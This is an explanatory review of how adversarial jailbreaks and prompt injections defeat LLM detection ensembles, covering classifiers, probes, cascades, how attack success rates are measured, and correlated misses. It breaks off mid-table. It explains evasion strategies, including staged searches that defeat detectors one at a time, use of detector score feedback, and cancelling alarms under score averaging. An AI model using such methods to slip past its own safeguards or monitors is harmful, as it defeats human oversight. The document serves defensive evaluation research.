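# How often adversarial attacks defeat deployed detection ensembles, and how much iteration and inside knowledge change the result

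## What a detection ensemble is and what an attack success rate counts

Companies that offer large language models to the public train them to refuse dangerous requests, such as help making a chemical weapon. Users have repeatedly found ways around this training, and several developers now also use separate detectors. A detection ensemble is a set of two or more detectors whose combined outputs determine whether the system blocks a request or an answer. Anthropic and OpenAI both use detection ensembles to guard some of their most capable models.

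Published success rates for attacks on such defences vary widely. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate of 0% for one attack and 71% for another against the same ensemble. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) covers attacks on 12 defences of various kinds, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their designers' own tests, and reports rates above 90% against most of them. The rates vary partly because some attacks are better than others, and partly because researchers differ in what they count as a success, how many tries they allow and what they let the attacker see.

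### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a toxic gas. An input classifier, a separate and usually smaller model, scores the request before the protected model answers it. If the score exceeds a set threshold, the system refuses. Otherwise the request goes to the protected model, which may still refuse because of its own training. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a report by the UK AI Security Institute's red team, getting past a model's own refusals is much easier than getting past the classifiers around it.

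If the model does answer, an output classifier judges the text without seeing the request. In Anthropic's systems it runs while the model is still writing, so it can cut an answer off in the middle. McKenzie and colleagues write an arrangement of this type as a simple rule. For a request q and the model's answer m(q), the system returns the answer only if

f_in(q) < t_in and f_out(m(q)) < t_out

where f_in and f_out are the scores of the two classifiers and t_in and t_out are their thresholds. In every other case the user gets an empty reply. Either detector can block on its own, so an attacker needs one prompt that gets under both thresholds and also persuades the model in between.

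An output classifier judges an answer without the request that prompted it, so it can miss a harmful answer written in code words that the request set up. For this reason, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in the Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced an earlier system's input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the request and answer together. McKenzie and colleagues made the opposite choice for their test system. They argue that an exchange classifier is directly exposed to the attacker's prompt, so a prompt that fools the input classifier might fool it too. In Anthropic's trials with human attackers, the exchange classifier resisted attacks better than the older pair, although the two systems guarded different models.

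A linear probe is a detector that needs much less computation than a separate classifier. For every token (a word or piece of a word) that the protected model processes, it computes a long list of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. A single flag stops everything that follows, so their probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens to reduce the chance that one odd token ends a harmless reply.

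Since a probe takes almost no compute, a developer can run it on all traffic and reserve a better classifier for the doubtful cases. This is called a cascade. In Anthropic's production system, for example, a probe screens everything, a second classifier examines what the probe flags, and the final decision is based on a weighted sum of the two scores. Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds about 1% to compute.

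### Thresholds and the price of strictness

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, such as chemistry students' questions. The false positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that a detector wrongly flags. Because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks, even a small rate affects many people. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds in their comparisons so that each classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They report that the first version of Anthropic's system refused 0.38% of real traffic, or 3,800 requests per million, which limited its use. The latest version refused 0.05%, or 500 per million, in a month-long trial. Both figures include correct refusals, so they are upper bounds on the share of traffic wrongly refused.

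A cascade eases the constraint at its first stage, because a flag there only uses computing time. Anthropic's probe flags about 5.5% of traffic, roughly a hundred times the share that the full system refuses.

Any attack success rate therefore applies to a particular level of strictness. McKenzie and colleagues let their ensembles refuse 15% of harmless queries, which they call impractically high for most uses. A prompt that scores below a strict threshold also scores below a looser one, so an attack that succeeds at this setting would do at least as well if the same detectors refused only 0.1% of harmless queries. Their 0% result, however, does not show that the attack would also fail at a threshold loose enough to deploy.

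The choice of harmless traffic also affects how detectors compare. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, even though all had the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt a user writes to get help from a model that its safeguards should prevent. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants text in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against the user's wishes. Nasr and colleagues list stealing private data, deleting files and sending unauthorized emails as typical aims.

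Testers can also recognise a successful injection more easily than a successful jailbreak. An injection succeeds when it causes a specific action, such as sending an email, and a program can often check whether that happened. A jailbreak succeeds when the model's text would be of real use to someone with bad intentions, which is a matter of judgement. A thief may need only one successful injection against one user, whereas someone trying to make a weapon needs correct answers to a series of questions. Jailbreak studies have therefore developed a larger and more confusing set of measures.

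### What the percentages count

The term attack success rate (ASR) suggests the share of attacks that succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published ASRs in fact count goals, normally the harmful questions on a test list. If the tester allows K attempts per question, a common definition is

ASR = (questions on which at least one of K attempts succeeds) / (all questions)

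If an attacker makes 20 attempts on each of ten questions, and succeeds exactly once on each of five questions and never on the other five, the attack success rate is 2.5% per attempt (5 of 200) and 50% per question (5 of 10).

Researchers do compare success rates that are based on different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and a rival 31%; the first figure came from the best of 392 responses per question and the second from a single response. They then took 160 questions that an earlier study had asked once each, without a jailbreak, and for which it had reported a success rate of 31% (the same number, by coincidence). When they asked each question 50 times, still without a jailbreak but at a setting that makes the model's answers more random, the success rate was 83%. The two studies used different automatic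 judges, so the gap is approximate, and the target was an older open model without detectors. The gap is still large enough to make an ASR hard to interpret when the number of tries is missing.

The choice of judge can change the ASR more than the number of tries does. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored the same translation-based attack on three open models with different evaluators. A check for the absence of refusal phrases gave an ASR of 96.0%, while a language model that graded the content of the answers gave 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

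Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect of judge errors in a formula. If a is the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge recognises and e the share of failures that it mistakes for successes, the expected result for single attempts is

reported ASR = s·a + e·(1 − a)

For a strong defence, a is close to zero, so most of the measured ASR comes from the second term. If e is 1%, a perfect defence would have a measured ASR of 1%. If the tester makes 100 attempts per question and counts the question as a success when the judge marks any attempt successful, the same defence would have a measured ASR of about 63%, assuming the judge's errors are independent.

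Cunningham and colleagues count an answer that a detector cuts off partway as a successful defence. They concede that this may understate the attack success rate, presumably because the attacker keeps whatever came before the cut.

Other studies grade answers with a rubric score, which is the share of expected technical details that an answer contains. Grading content is useful because the disguises that get a request past a detector often damage the answer. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such disguises on a difficult science test, and the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. But a rubric score is easy to misread as a success rate. UK AISI reports that its automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers raised the average score on a set of harmful questions from 0% to 25.5%. Every answer could have been about a quarter complete, or about a quarter of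 the answers could have been complete and the rest empty. When the testers took the best of 50 attempts on each question, the average rose to 39.9%.

Developers who worry about weapons care most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most or all harmful questions in a domain. Each study sets its own criteria. UK AISI requires the jailbreak to work on a range of questions that were not used to develop it. The strictest test in the Anthropic paper requires answers to all eight of its target questions, each with at least half the rubric score of a model without safeguards. The paper also defines a lower category, the high-risk vulnerability, which requires more than five of the eight.

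Cunningham and colleagues report high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries because attackers gave different systems different amounts of attention. Participants found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older pair of classifiers (0.019 per thousand) and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier (0.009 per thousand). The apparent halving is based on very few discoveries, and the two found against the exchange classifier are not far from the roughly four expected at the older rate. These rates measure how rarely people find a working method, not the chance that a given attempt succeeds, because a method may work repeatedly once someone has found it.

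The same search can also be measured by the time and money an attacker spends before the first success. The one jailbreak that met the eight-question bar against the exchange classifier took 100 hours by its finder's own estimate, and the four against the older system took 27 hours on average. UK AISI reports that its attack on Anthropic's classifiers cost about $330 and used about 660,000 queries. Those figures cover only running the finished method, which took months of research to develop.

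### Repeated attempts

Many of these differences come down to the number of tries. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then one attempt fails with probability 1 − p and all of n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.5%, this gives a chance of at least one success of 0.5% after one attempt, about 39% after 100 and about 99% after 1,000. The chance passes 50% at the 139th attempt. A defence that stops 199 out of 200 attacks would therefore almost certainly fail against an attacker who used a script to make 1,000 attempts in an afternoon.

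Real attempts are not independent, and measurements of several of Anthropic's Claude models show how far off the formula can be. The prompt injection figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* for Opus 4.5, VentureBeat for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) for the two later models. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

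| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

Measured attack success rates rise with each extra attempt, but more slowly than the formula predicts, and the gap is widest when there are many attempts. These tests were run on models, not specifically on detection ensembles. The attack success rate for Opus 4.6 with safeguards on was 57.1% after 200 attempts.

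The shortfall probably arises mainly because some targets are harder than others. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success on half the questions in a list and no chance on the other half, the average is again 0.5% per attempt, but the overall success rate is about 32% after 100 attempts and can never exceed 50%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the same mechanism in an open model. Over most of the range of randomness settings they tried, the average success rate on a single try stayed near 20%, but success within 49 tries rose with randomness because more questions went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Two systems with the same single-attempt rate can therefore have quite different success rates after many attempts.

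Attacks vary, as do questions. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that even one family of attacks has many variants with different success rates, so a single attack success rate is incomplete without information on how much the rates vary.

Other departures from the formula depend on what the attacker and the defender do between attempts. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score, so it will usually block a prompt again if the attacker resends it unchanged. An attacker who revises the prompt after each refusal may raise p over successive attempts, in which case the formula underestimates the chance of success. A developer can keep n small by closing the account after the tenth refusal. A measured curve of success against attempts is therefore more useful than an extrapolation from one point, but few developers publish one. VentureBeat compared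 developers' safety documents on prompt injection and found that only Anthropic's showed results for increasing numbers of attempts, while OpenAI's gave a single score.

### Attempts, feedback, knowledge and privilege

Reports often call an attacker "strong" or "well resourced" without specifying four separate conditions: how many attempts the attacker makes, what feedback each attempt returns, what the attacker knows about the defence beforehand, and whether the test lifts restrictions that bind ordinary users. UK AISI's attack on Anthropic's classifiers was extreme in some of these respects and modest in others. It used 660,000 queries from accounts exempt from bans, but each query revealed only whether the classifier had flagged the input, and the method needed no view of the classifier's inner workings.

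The exemption from bans is a testing privilege that ordinary users lack. It allows testers to continue their attempts but gives them no information about the classifier. Inside knowledge, by contrast, means facts about a defence that an ordinary user does not have, such as the categories of content on which the developer trained a detector. This knowledge can leak, and an outsider who obtains it can use it from any account.

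Feedback and technical access are commonly graded in levels. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three, to which the table adds the attacker who practises elsewhere.

| Access level | What the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| Transfer attack | A substitute system for practice; the real target sees only the finished attack |
| Decision-only access | Whether the system blocked each request, and the answer if it did not |
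| Score access | The decision and the detector's confidence in it |
| White-box access | The detector's weights, so that the attacker can compute how any change to a prompt would alter the score |

An ensemble adds a complication, which McKenzie and colleagues include in their scheme: whether the attacker can tell which component blocked a request.

None of these levels specifies the number of attempts. An attack that adapts to a defence over hundreds of thousands of queries is still a black-box attack if each query returned only a decision. The attacker has learned a great deal about where the classifier's boundary lies, but through the same interface that every customer uses. A sufficiently skilled outsider could in principle do the same. In practice, UK AISI notes that repeated flags on a standard account would probably lead to a ban, an obstacle that the testing privilege removed.

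## What theory predicts when detectors are combined

Developers combine detectors because they expect one to catch what another misses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual argument for layers as a formula. If the layers fail independently, the probability that an attack gets past all of them is the product of their individual miss probabilities. Two independent detectors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 10% × 10% = 1%.

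But if both detectors miss exactly the same attacks, the pair still misses 10%. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework of safeguards for generative AI, calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact", because layers that share training data, base models or infrastructure fail together.

### Joint misses and correlation

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the general case for two detectors that judge the same input as

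P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With both miss rates at 10%, this becomes 1% + 9%·ρ. A correlation of zero gives 1%, a correlation of 0.4 gives 4.6% and a correlation of 1 gives 10%. The pair could even do slightly better than 1% if each detector were unusually good at the attacks that the other misses.

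Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often detectors missed the same harmful actions, using 560 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a company's database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time, a correlation of about 0.43. A layer of 174 fixed text rules missed 13.4%. The rules and one of the judges both missed only 1.3% of the actions, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Both judges were Claude models, but Yang found no reliable advantage in pairing judges from different companies.

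Detectors that share no mechanism can still miss the same attacks, because some attacks are hard for all of them. Suppose a fifth of attacks are hard, each detector independently misses half of those, and both catch everything else. Each detector then misses 10% of all attacks, and both miss the same 5%, which is about what Yang measured for the two judges. Yang's estimates of how much of the judges' overlap came from shared difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

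The same measurements show why a detector's accuracy alone is a poor guide to what it adds. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. A detector can also be independent and still perform poorly. The original rules missed 53% of harmful actions in a set of cases from areas they did not cover, so they could at best have halved a judge's misses there. Yang also measured the joint rates on actions that nobody had rewritten to evade the detectors.

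### False positives and the rule for combining

When any detector may block, false positives accumulate. If each of n detectors wrongly flags a share f of harmless traffic, independently of the others, the ensemble wrongly blocks

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Two detectors that each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless requests will together flag almost 0.2% if they rarely flag the same ones. That is about 2,000 harmless requests per million instead of 1,000. To bring the total back to 0.1%, the developer has to make each detector less sensitive, so that it wrongly flags only about 0.05% but also misses more attacks. If both detectors wrongly flag the same requests, the total is no higher than with one detector.

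Predictions from individual rates can also be too optimistic. Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled seven safeguards and estimated from their separate results that the stack would refuse 60% of a set of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. Interference between the safeguards may explain the gap, since some of them alter the prompt or the way the model generates its answer.

A developer can instead average the detectors' scores and apply one threshold to the result. Two mildly suspicious scores can then add up to a block, and a single odd score counts for less. If two scores have the same variance σ² and a correlation r, the variance of their average is

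σ²(1 + r)/2

Averaging two detectors' scores halves the variance if the scores are uncorrelated, but leaves it unchanged if they are perfectly correlated. When the variance falls, harmless traffic produces fewer extreme scores, so the developer can set a stricter threshold at the same false positive rate.

In a cascade, the second detector sees only the requests that the first escalates, so an attack gets through if either stage clears it. Adding the second stage therefore increases misses and reduces false positives, the reverse of letting either detector block. To limit the misses, developers set the first stage to escalate generously.

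The following calculation compares these arrangements at a total false positive rate of 0.1%. It assumes that scores follow bell curves with the same spread for attacks and harmless requests, that the two detectors are equally good and independent, and that one detector alone would miss 10% of attacks. The cascade's first stage escalates 5.5% of harmless traffic, and the second stage's score alone determines which escalated requests are flagged.

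| Arrangement | An attack gets through if | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | Its score is below the threshold | 10% |
| Two detectors, either may block | Both scores are below their thresholds | 2.0% |
| Cascade | Either stage clears it | 1.4% |
| Two detectors, scores averaged | The average is below the threshold | 0.1% |

The second arrangement misses 2.0% of attacks, twice the 1% that simple multiplication gives, because each detector misses 14% at its looser threshold. If the two detectors missed the same attacks but raised different false alarms, the pair would miss 14%, which is worse than one detector alone. The miss rate for averaging also rises with correlation, to about 2.5% if the scores have a correlation of 0.5 and to 10% if the correlation is 1.

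The advantage of averaging in this table holds for attacks not tailored to the ensemble. An attacker who can push one detector's score very low can cancel an alarm from the other. In this example, a prompt passes if its average score is below about 2.2. A prompt that scores 5 on one detector and −1 on the other averages 2 and passes, although the first detector would have blocked it if either detector could block on its own.

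Anthropic's cascade decides escalated cases with a weighted sum that gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the external classifier a weight of 0.45. An attacker who keeps the probe's score below the escalation threshold never has to evade the external classifier.

### Error correlation in Anthropic's ensemble

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether a probe and an external classifier make different mistakes. They took about 7,000 stored exchanges in which human red-teamers, invited by the company to attack its systems, had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They used only exchanges from people whose work had never been used to train the classifiers. They compared a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two external classifiers, one about a third the size of the other, and held the refusal rate equal for every detector and ensemble.

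The Spearman rank correlation measures how similarly two detectors order the exchanges from least to most suspicious. It was lower between the probe and the larger external classifier than between the two external classifiers. Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's score also gave the lowest attack success rate of the combinations tested, while combining the two external classifiers brought only modest gains. The probe was trained on the same kind of data as the external classifiers, with labels from a related classifier, so its different errors probably come from reading the protected model's activations instead of the text.

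The result fits the theory, but the evidence is weaker than a test of the theory requires. A rank correlation covers all the exchanges, including those that both detectors catch easily, whereas the joint miss rate depends on the few that score below both thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues also chose each pair's weights to minimise the attack success rate on the same exchanges they used to report that rate, which makes the ensembles look better than they are. This bias is probably small for the best pair, since equal weights performed almost as well.

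A more serious limit is that nobody revised the prompts in these exchanges in response to the ensemble, although human attackers did later test the production system. Such revision can make a large difference against probes. Alotaibi and Ahmed trained a probe on Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, that blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful requests. It blocked none of 100 prompts optimised by an automated search that used knowledge of the defence and ran 30 rounds of 24 candidates for each request. A similar probe on Llama 2, a model with stronger safety training, still blocked 49%. Anthropic's probe reads every layer of a much newer model, so these figures do not predict its performance, but they show that a probe can block most unrevised attacks and still fail against optimised ones.

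### Why search changes the sum

A joint miss rate is an average over some collection of attacks. An attacker can instead search for attacks that every detector misses, so the relevant measure is how much effort it takes to find one.

Suppose an attacker generates prompts at random, and each of two detectors misses one in 1,000 of them. If the detectors are independent, one prompt in 1,000,000 gets past both. An attacker who learns only whether the system as a whole blocked a prompt therefore needs 1,000,000 tries on average.

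An attacker who can tell which detector blocked a prompt may be able to get past the detectors one at a time. Getting past the first takes about 1,000 tries. If the attacker can keep what worked while searching for a way past the second, that search takes about another 1,000, for a total of about 2,000. In general, if one candidate in N passes each of k detectors, the blind search takes Nᵏ tries and the staged search takes k·N. Adding a third detector would therefore raise the blind search to a billion tries but the staged search to only 3,000. McKenzie and colleagues built a staged attack that breaks a pipeline one component at a time.

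The 2,000 figure assumes that the attacker can tell which detector blocked a prompt and, after getting past the first detector, can test candidates against the second. It also assumes that the two partial solutions work together, that the protected model still gives a useful answer to the combined prompt, and that the developer does not close the attacker's account. Finally, it assumes that the attacker learns nothing within each stage. A real attacker who improves with practice would need fewer tries.

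Searching in stages still takes far fewer tries than a blind search when solving the second detector often undoes the solution to the first. If only one in ten solutions to the second detector leaves the first solution intact, the second stage takes 10,000 tries and the whole search takes 11,000, about one-ninetieth as many as the blind search.

The blind attacker's average of 1,000,000 tries is much more fragile, because it assumes that the detectors' misses are completely independent. At a miss rate of 0.1%, a correlation of just 0.01 between the misses lowers the average to about 91,000 tries. With the correlation of 0.43 implied by Yang's two judges, it would be about 2,300, almost as low as for the staged attacker. Correlations measured at a 10% miss rate may not hold at 0.1%, but the formula shows that when detectors are individually strong, even a slight correlation accounts for most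 of their joint miss rate. Even a million tries may be within reach, since UK AISI's testers, who were exempt from bans, used about two-thirds as many.

Developers can make staged search harder by hiding which component blocked a request. Averaging the components' scores helps because the attacker can observe only one decision. Separate input and output classifiers are harder to disguise. An attacker who sees an answer stop in the middle can infer that the prompt passed the input classifier.

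### Precedents from image classifiers

Researchers had a similar argument about image classifiers before chatbots became common. An adversarial example is an image altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Some proposed detectors for such images, and others then tested the detectors against attackers who knew about them.

Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. One of them caught 98% of altered images of handwritten digits when the attacker did not account for it. An attacker with white-box access succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger. Five of the ten detectors gave no extra protection against a white-box attacker, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

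Combining such detectors did not solve the problem. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, combined three of them so that any one could block an image. The alteration that an attacker with white-box access needed to fool the system on small colour photographs rose from 0.11 to 0.18 on their scale, which was still too small to see. Images built to fool one detector also fooled another 18% to 96% of the time, depending on the pair. Low transfer between two detectors did not protect the ensemble, because the attacker could search for images that passed all three at once.

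A defence could also pass tests against optimised attacks and still be vulnerable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven worked largely by disrupting the calculation that attackers use to find helpful changes, without removing the underlying weakness. Attacks that repaired this calculation fully defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other.

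By 2020 most designers were testing their defences against adaptive attacks of their own, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still broke thirteen published defences, including three ensembles of classifiers. One ensemble, whose members were trained to make different errors, had a reported accuracy of 48% under attack, but that test had stopped too early, after 10 iterations. Tramèr and colleagues had the model's weights and ran the same general attack with larger steps and 250 iterations, which reduced accuracy to 10%. Repeated runs and a second search method reduced it to 0%.

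These precedents are strong evidence that results from weak or unrevised attacks overstate a defence's strength, but they are less useful for predicting success rates against today's detection ensembles. An image attacker with white-box access can make tiny, continuous changes and calculate the effect of each. Prompts consist of separate words, so they cannot be changed as gradually, and outsiders do not have the weights of a commercial classifier. Nasr and colleagues note that methods based on such calculations remain unreliable against language models, where skilled people often do better than automated attacks.

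### Assuming that the attacker knows the design

Most of the image studies gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence. This follows the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a cipher should remain secure even if everything about it except the key becomes public. A defence that depends on a secret design can fail for all its users at once when the secret gets out. Nasr and colleagues apply the principle to language models and assume that the attacker knows the design and has ample computing power.

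The analogy with ciphers is imperfect because a detection ensemble has no real counterpart to a key. A developer has to retrain a compromised classifier, whereas a key takes seconds to replace. Every decision a classifier makes also reveals a little about where its boundary lies, while using a good cipher reveals almost nothing about its key.

Secrecy can still make an attacker's job harder. In the search example, hiding which detector blocked a prompt multiplies the attacker's work by 500 if the detectors are independent. Carlini and Wagner also tested an attacker who knew the type of detector and how it was trained, but did not have its weights. They call this the hardest setting for the attacker, who has to rely on a transfer attack. Their attacks still worked, so keeping the weights secret added work but did not stop a capable attacker.

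The two positions address different questions. Nasr and colleagues say they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. They distinguish a cipher that would take more computation to break than anyone has from a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day. Requiring a day of computation gives a developer little protection against well-funded attackers, but it may be most of the protection against impatient amateurs, provided that nobody publishes the finished attack.

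### Quantities that calculation cannot supply

The formulas take miss rates and correlations as inputs, and these change with the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a filter for improbable text blocked every prompt from one attack method and none from another. Their strongest safeguard, a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters, cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3% under one automated search. Under a second method, with a thirtieth of the search budget, 19% of attempts succeeded. The attacker knew the defence in both cases.

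Correlation is also ambiguous. Researchers can attack each detector separately and check whether the same harmful questions get through, or show both detectors the same prompt and check whether both miss it. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that neither result predicts what happens when someone attacks the assembled system, where a single prompt has to get past every component in sequence. In their data, the first method gave correlations of up to 0.65 between pairs of safeguards, but two independent runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62. Most of the apparent overlap between safeguards arose because some questions are easier to get answered than others.

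The search example also depends on values that theory doesn't supply. Calculating the attacker's effort requires knowing how often partial solutions combine, how much the attacker learns from each refusal, and whether the final answer is still useful. Attacking the whole system is the only way to measure these values for a particular ensemble.

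## Experiments that hold the defence fixed and let the attacker iterate

Researchers can measure what iteration adds by comparing a fixed set of attacks, assembled in advance, with an adaptive attack, which the attacker revises after seeing how the defence responds. The defence, the protected model and the target tasks stay the same in both tests. Nasr and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, made this comparison for a wide range of defences.

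### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Three of the 12 defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material, and RPO adds an automatically optimised protective instruction. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a secret the attacker presumably does not know.

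The remaining four are separate detectors for prompt injections. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is a proprietary Google product.

In all the attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes candidates, scores them and revises the most promising. The attacks differ in who or what does the revising and in what the attacker can see.

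| Attack | Access and feedback | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | White-box access to the protected model | 500 steps of 512 queries in the method's original form |
| Reinforcement learning | The system's outputs and a score, based partly on the model's internal probabilities | 32 sessions of five rounds per target |
| Search | The agent's responses, plus the detector's score and flag where there was a detector | Up to 800 queries per scenario |
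| People | A live view of the agent's actions, but no word of any defence | More than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes |

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. They gave the reinforcement-learning attacker the methodology section of each defence's paper, so its results reflect both iteration and knowledge of the design. The search attack worked from feedback on its earlier attempts, so its results better isolate the effect of iteration.

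### Fixed and adaptive results on the same tasks

The most useful comparison uses AgentDojo, a public test suite in which an AI agent does office work, such as answering email, and encounters planted instructions. Nasr and colleagues selected 80 scenarios and used a single template supplied with AgentDojo as the fixed attack. They counted the adaptive attack as successful in a scenario if its search found at least one working injection within 800 queries, so the percentages below are shares of scenarios. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

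| Defence | Fixed template, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
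| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

In the Gemini experiments, Nasr and colleagues report that the search succeeded in more than 90% of scenarios against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and in 71% against PIGuard. The fixed template had succeeded in 15% to 28% of scenarios against the first three detectors, but in none against PIGuard.

On GPT-5 Mini the fixed template never succeeded, with or without a defence, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios when the model was undefended. A developer who tested a detector on this model with only the template would have measured a 0% attack success rate, although the detector contributed nothing to it. A fixed attack set can therefore make a detector look effective when the protected model already resists those attacks.

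The undefended model is also the right baseline for the adaptive results. Without a defence, the search succeeded in every scenario on Gemini, so PromptGuard lowered the attack success rate by 6 percentage points, Protect AI and Model Armor by 10 each, and PIGuard by 29. With 80 scenarios, a difference of a few points could be due to chance. The 81% for Protect AI on GPT-5 Mini covers a different set of tasks, because Nasr and colleagues left out those in which the detector mistook the secret that the attacker wanted for an attack and removed it. The figure therefore does not show that the detector helped the attacker.

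The other defences did no better against adaptive attacks. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the search reached 96%. Reinforcement learning reached 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests, and succeeded in every case against StruQ. Its scores could also mislead the testers, because repetition alone raised the score against StruQ without exposing a real weakness in the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand.

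The attack on Data Sentinel shows how much a result can depend on when the tester stops. Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails. Its designers reported that it missed almost no attacks, and the reinforcement-learning attacker's early failures were consistent with that. Midway through training, the attacker found a few prompts that partly worked, refined them quickly and eventually bypassed the defence in every case.

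The results of testing monitors that watch AI agents for harmful actions also depend on the choice of attacks. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), by UK AISI's red team, reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them.

### What the detectors cost the attacker and the user

A detector that fails to stop an attack may still slow it down. On undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search needed 13 queries. The median rose to 21 with PromptGuard, 22 with Model Armor, 30 with Protect AI and 46 with PIGuard. These medians exclude scenarios where the search failed, so they understate the delay, especially for PIGuard. On GPT-5 Mini, the undefended median was 58 queries, and no detector raised it above 82.

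Even the largest of these delays is short for an automated attacker. One likely reason is that the search received the detector's confidence score as well as its decision, so the attacker could identify whether the detector or the model was blocking an attempt and measure progress against each. The staged search described in the previous section depends mainly on this feedback. If a company returned only a refusal, the attacker would probably need more queries. Nasr and colleagues did not repeat the search without the detector's score, so we can't tell from their data how many more.

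The detectors also interfered with ordinary tasks. With either Protect AI or PIGuard, the Gemini agent completed only 39% of them, compared with 74% without a detector. Few companies would accept that loss, so a usable version of PIGuard would need a looser threshold, and its attack success rate would probably be above 71%. PromptGuard reduced task completion on Gemini by only two percentage points, but it gave little protection.

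Nasr and colleagues found that the attacker's progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. They suspect that running several independent searches on a scenario would help the attacker more than extending one. The 800-query limit therefore matters less to these results than the decision to run only one search per scenario.

### Evidence on combined defences

Nasr and colleagues evaluated each defence in isolation, but they write that their attacks continued to succeed "even when multiple guardrails are combined" and that stacking more detectors does not solve the problem. Their detailed results include no attack success rate for two or more detectors running together. The closest evidence comes from one detector guarding a model that already has its own defence.

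Nasr and colleagues ran the same detectors on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and on MetaSecAlign, a version of that model with extra training against injections. This lets readers compare a detector alone with a detector plus the extra training.

| Detector | Llama 3.3: fixed | Llama 3.3: adaptive | Median queries | MetaSecAlign: fixed | MetaSecAlign: adaptive | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
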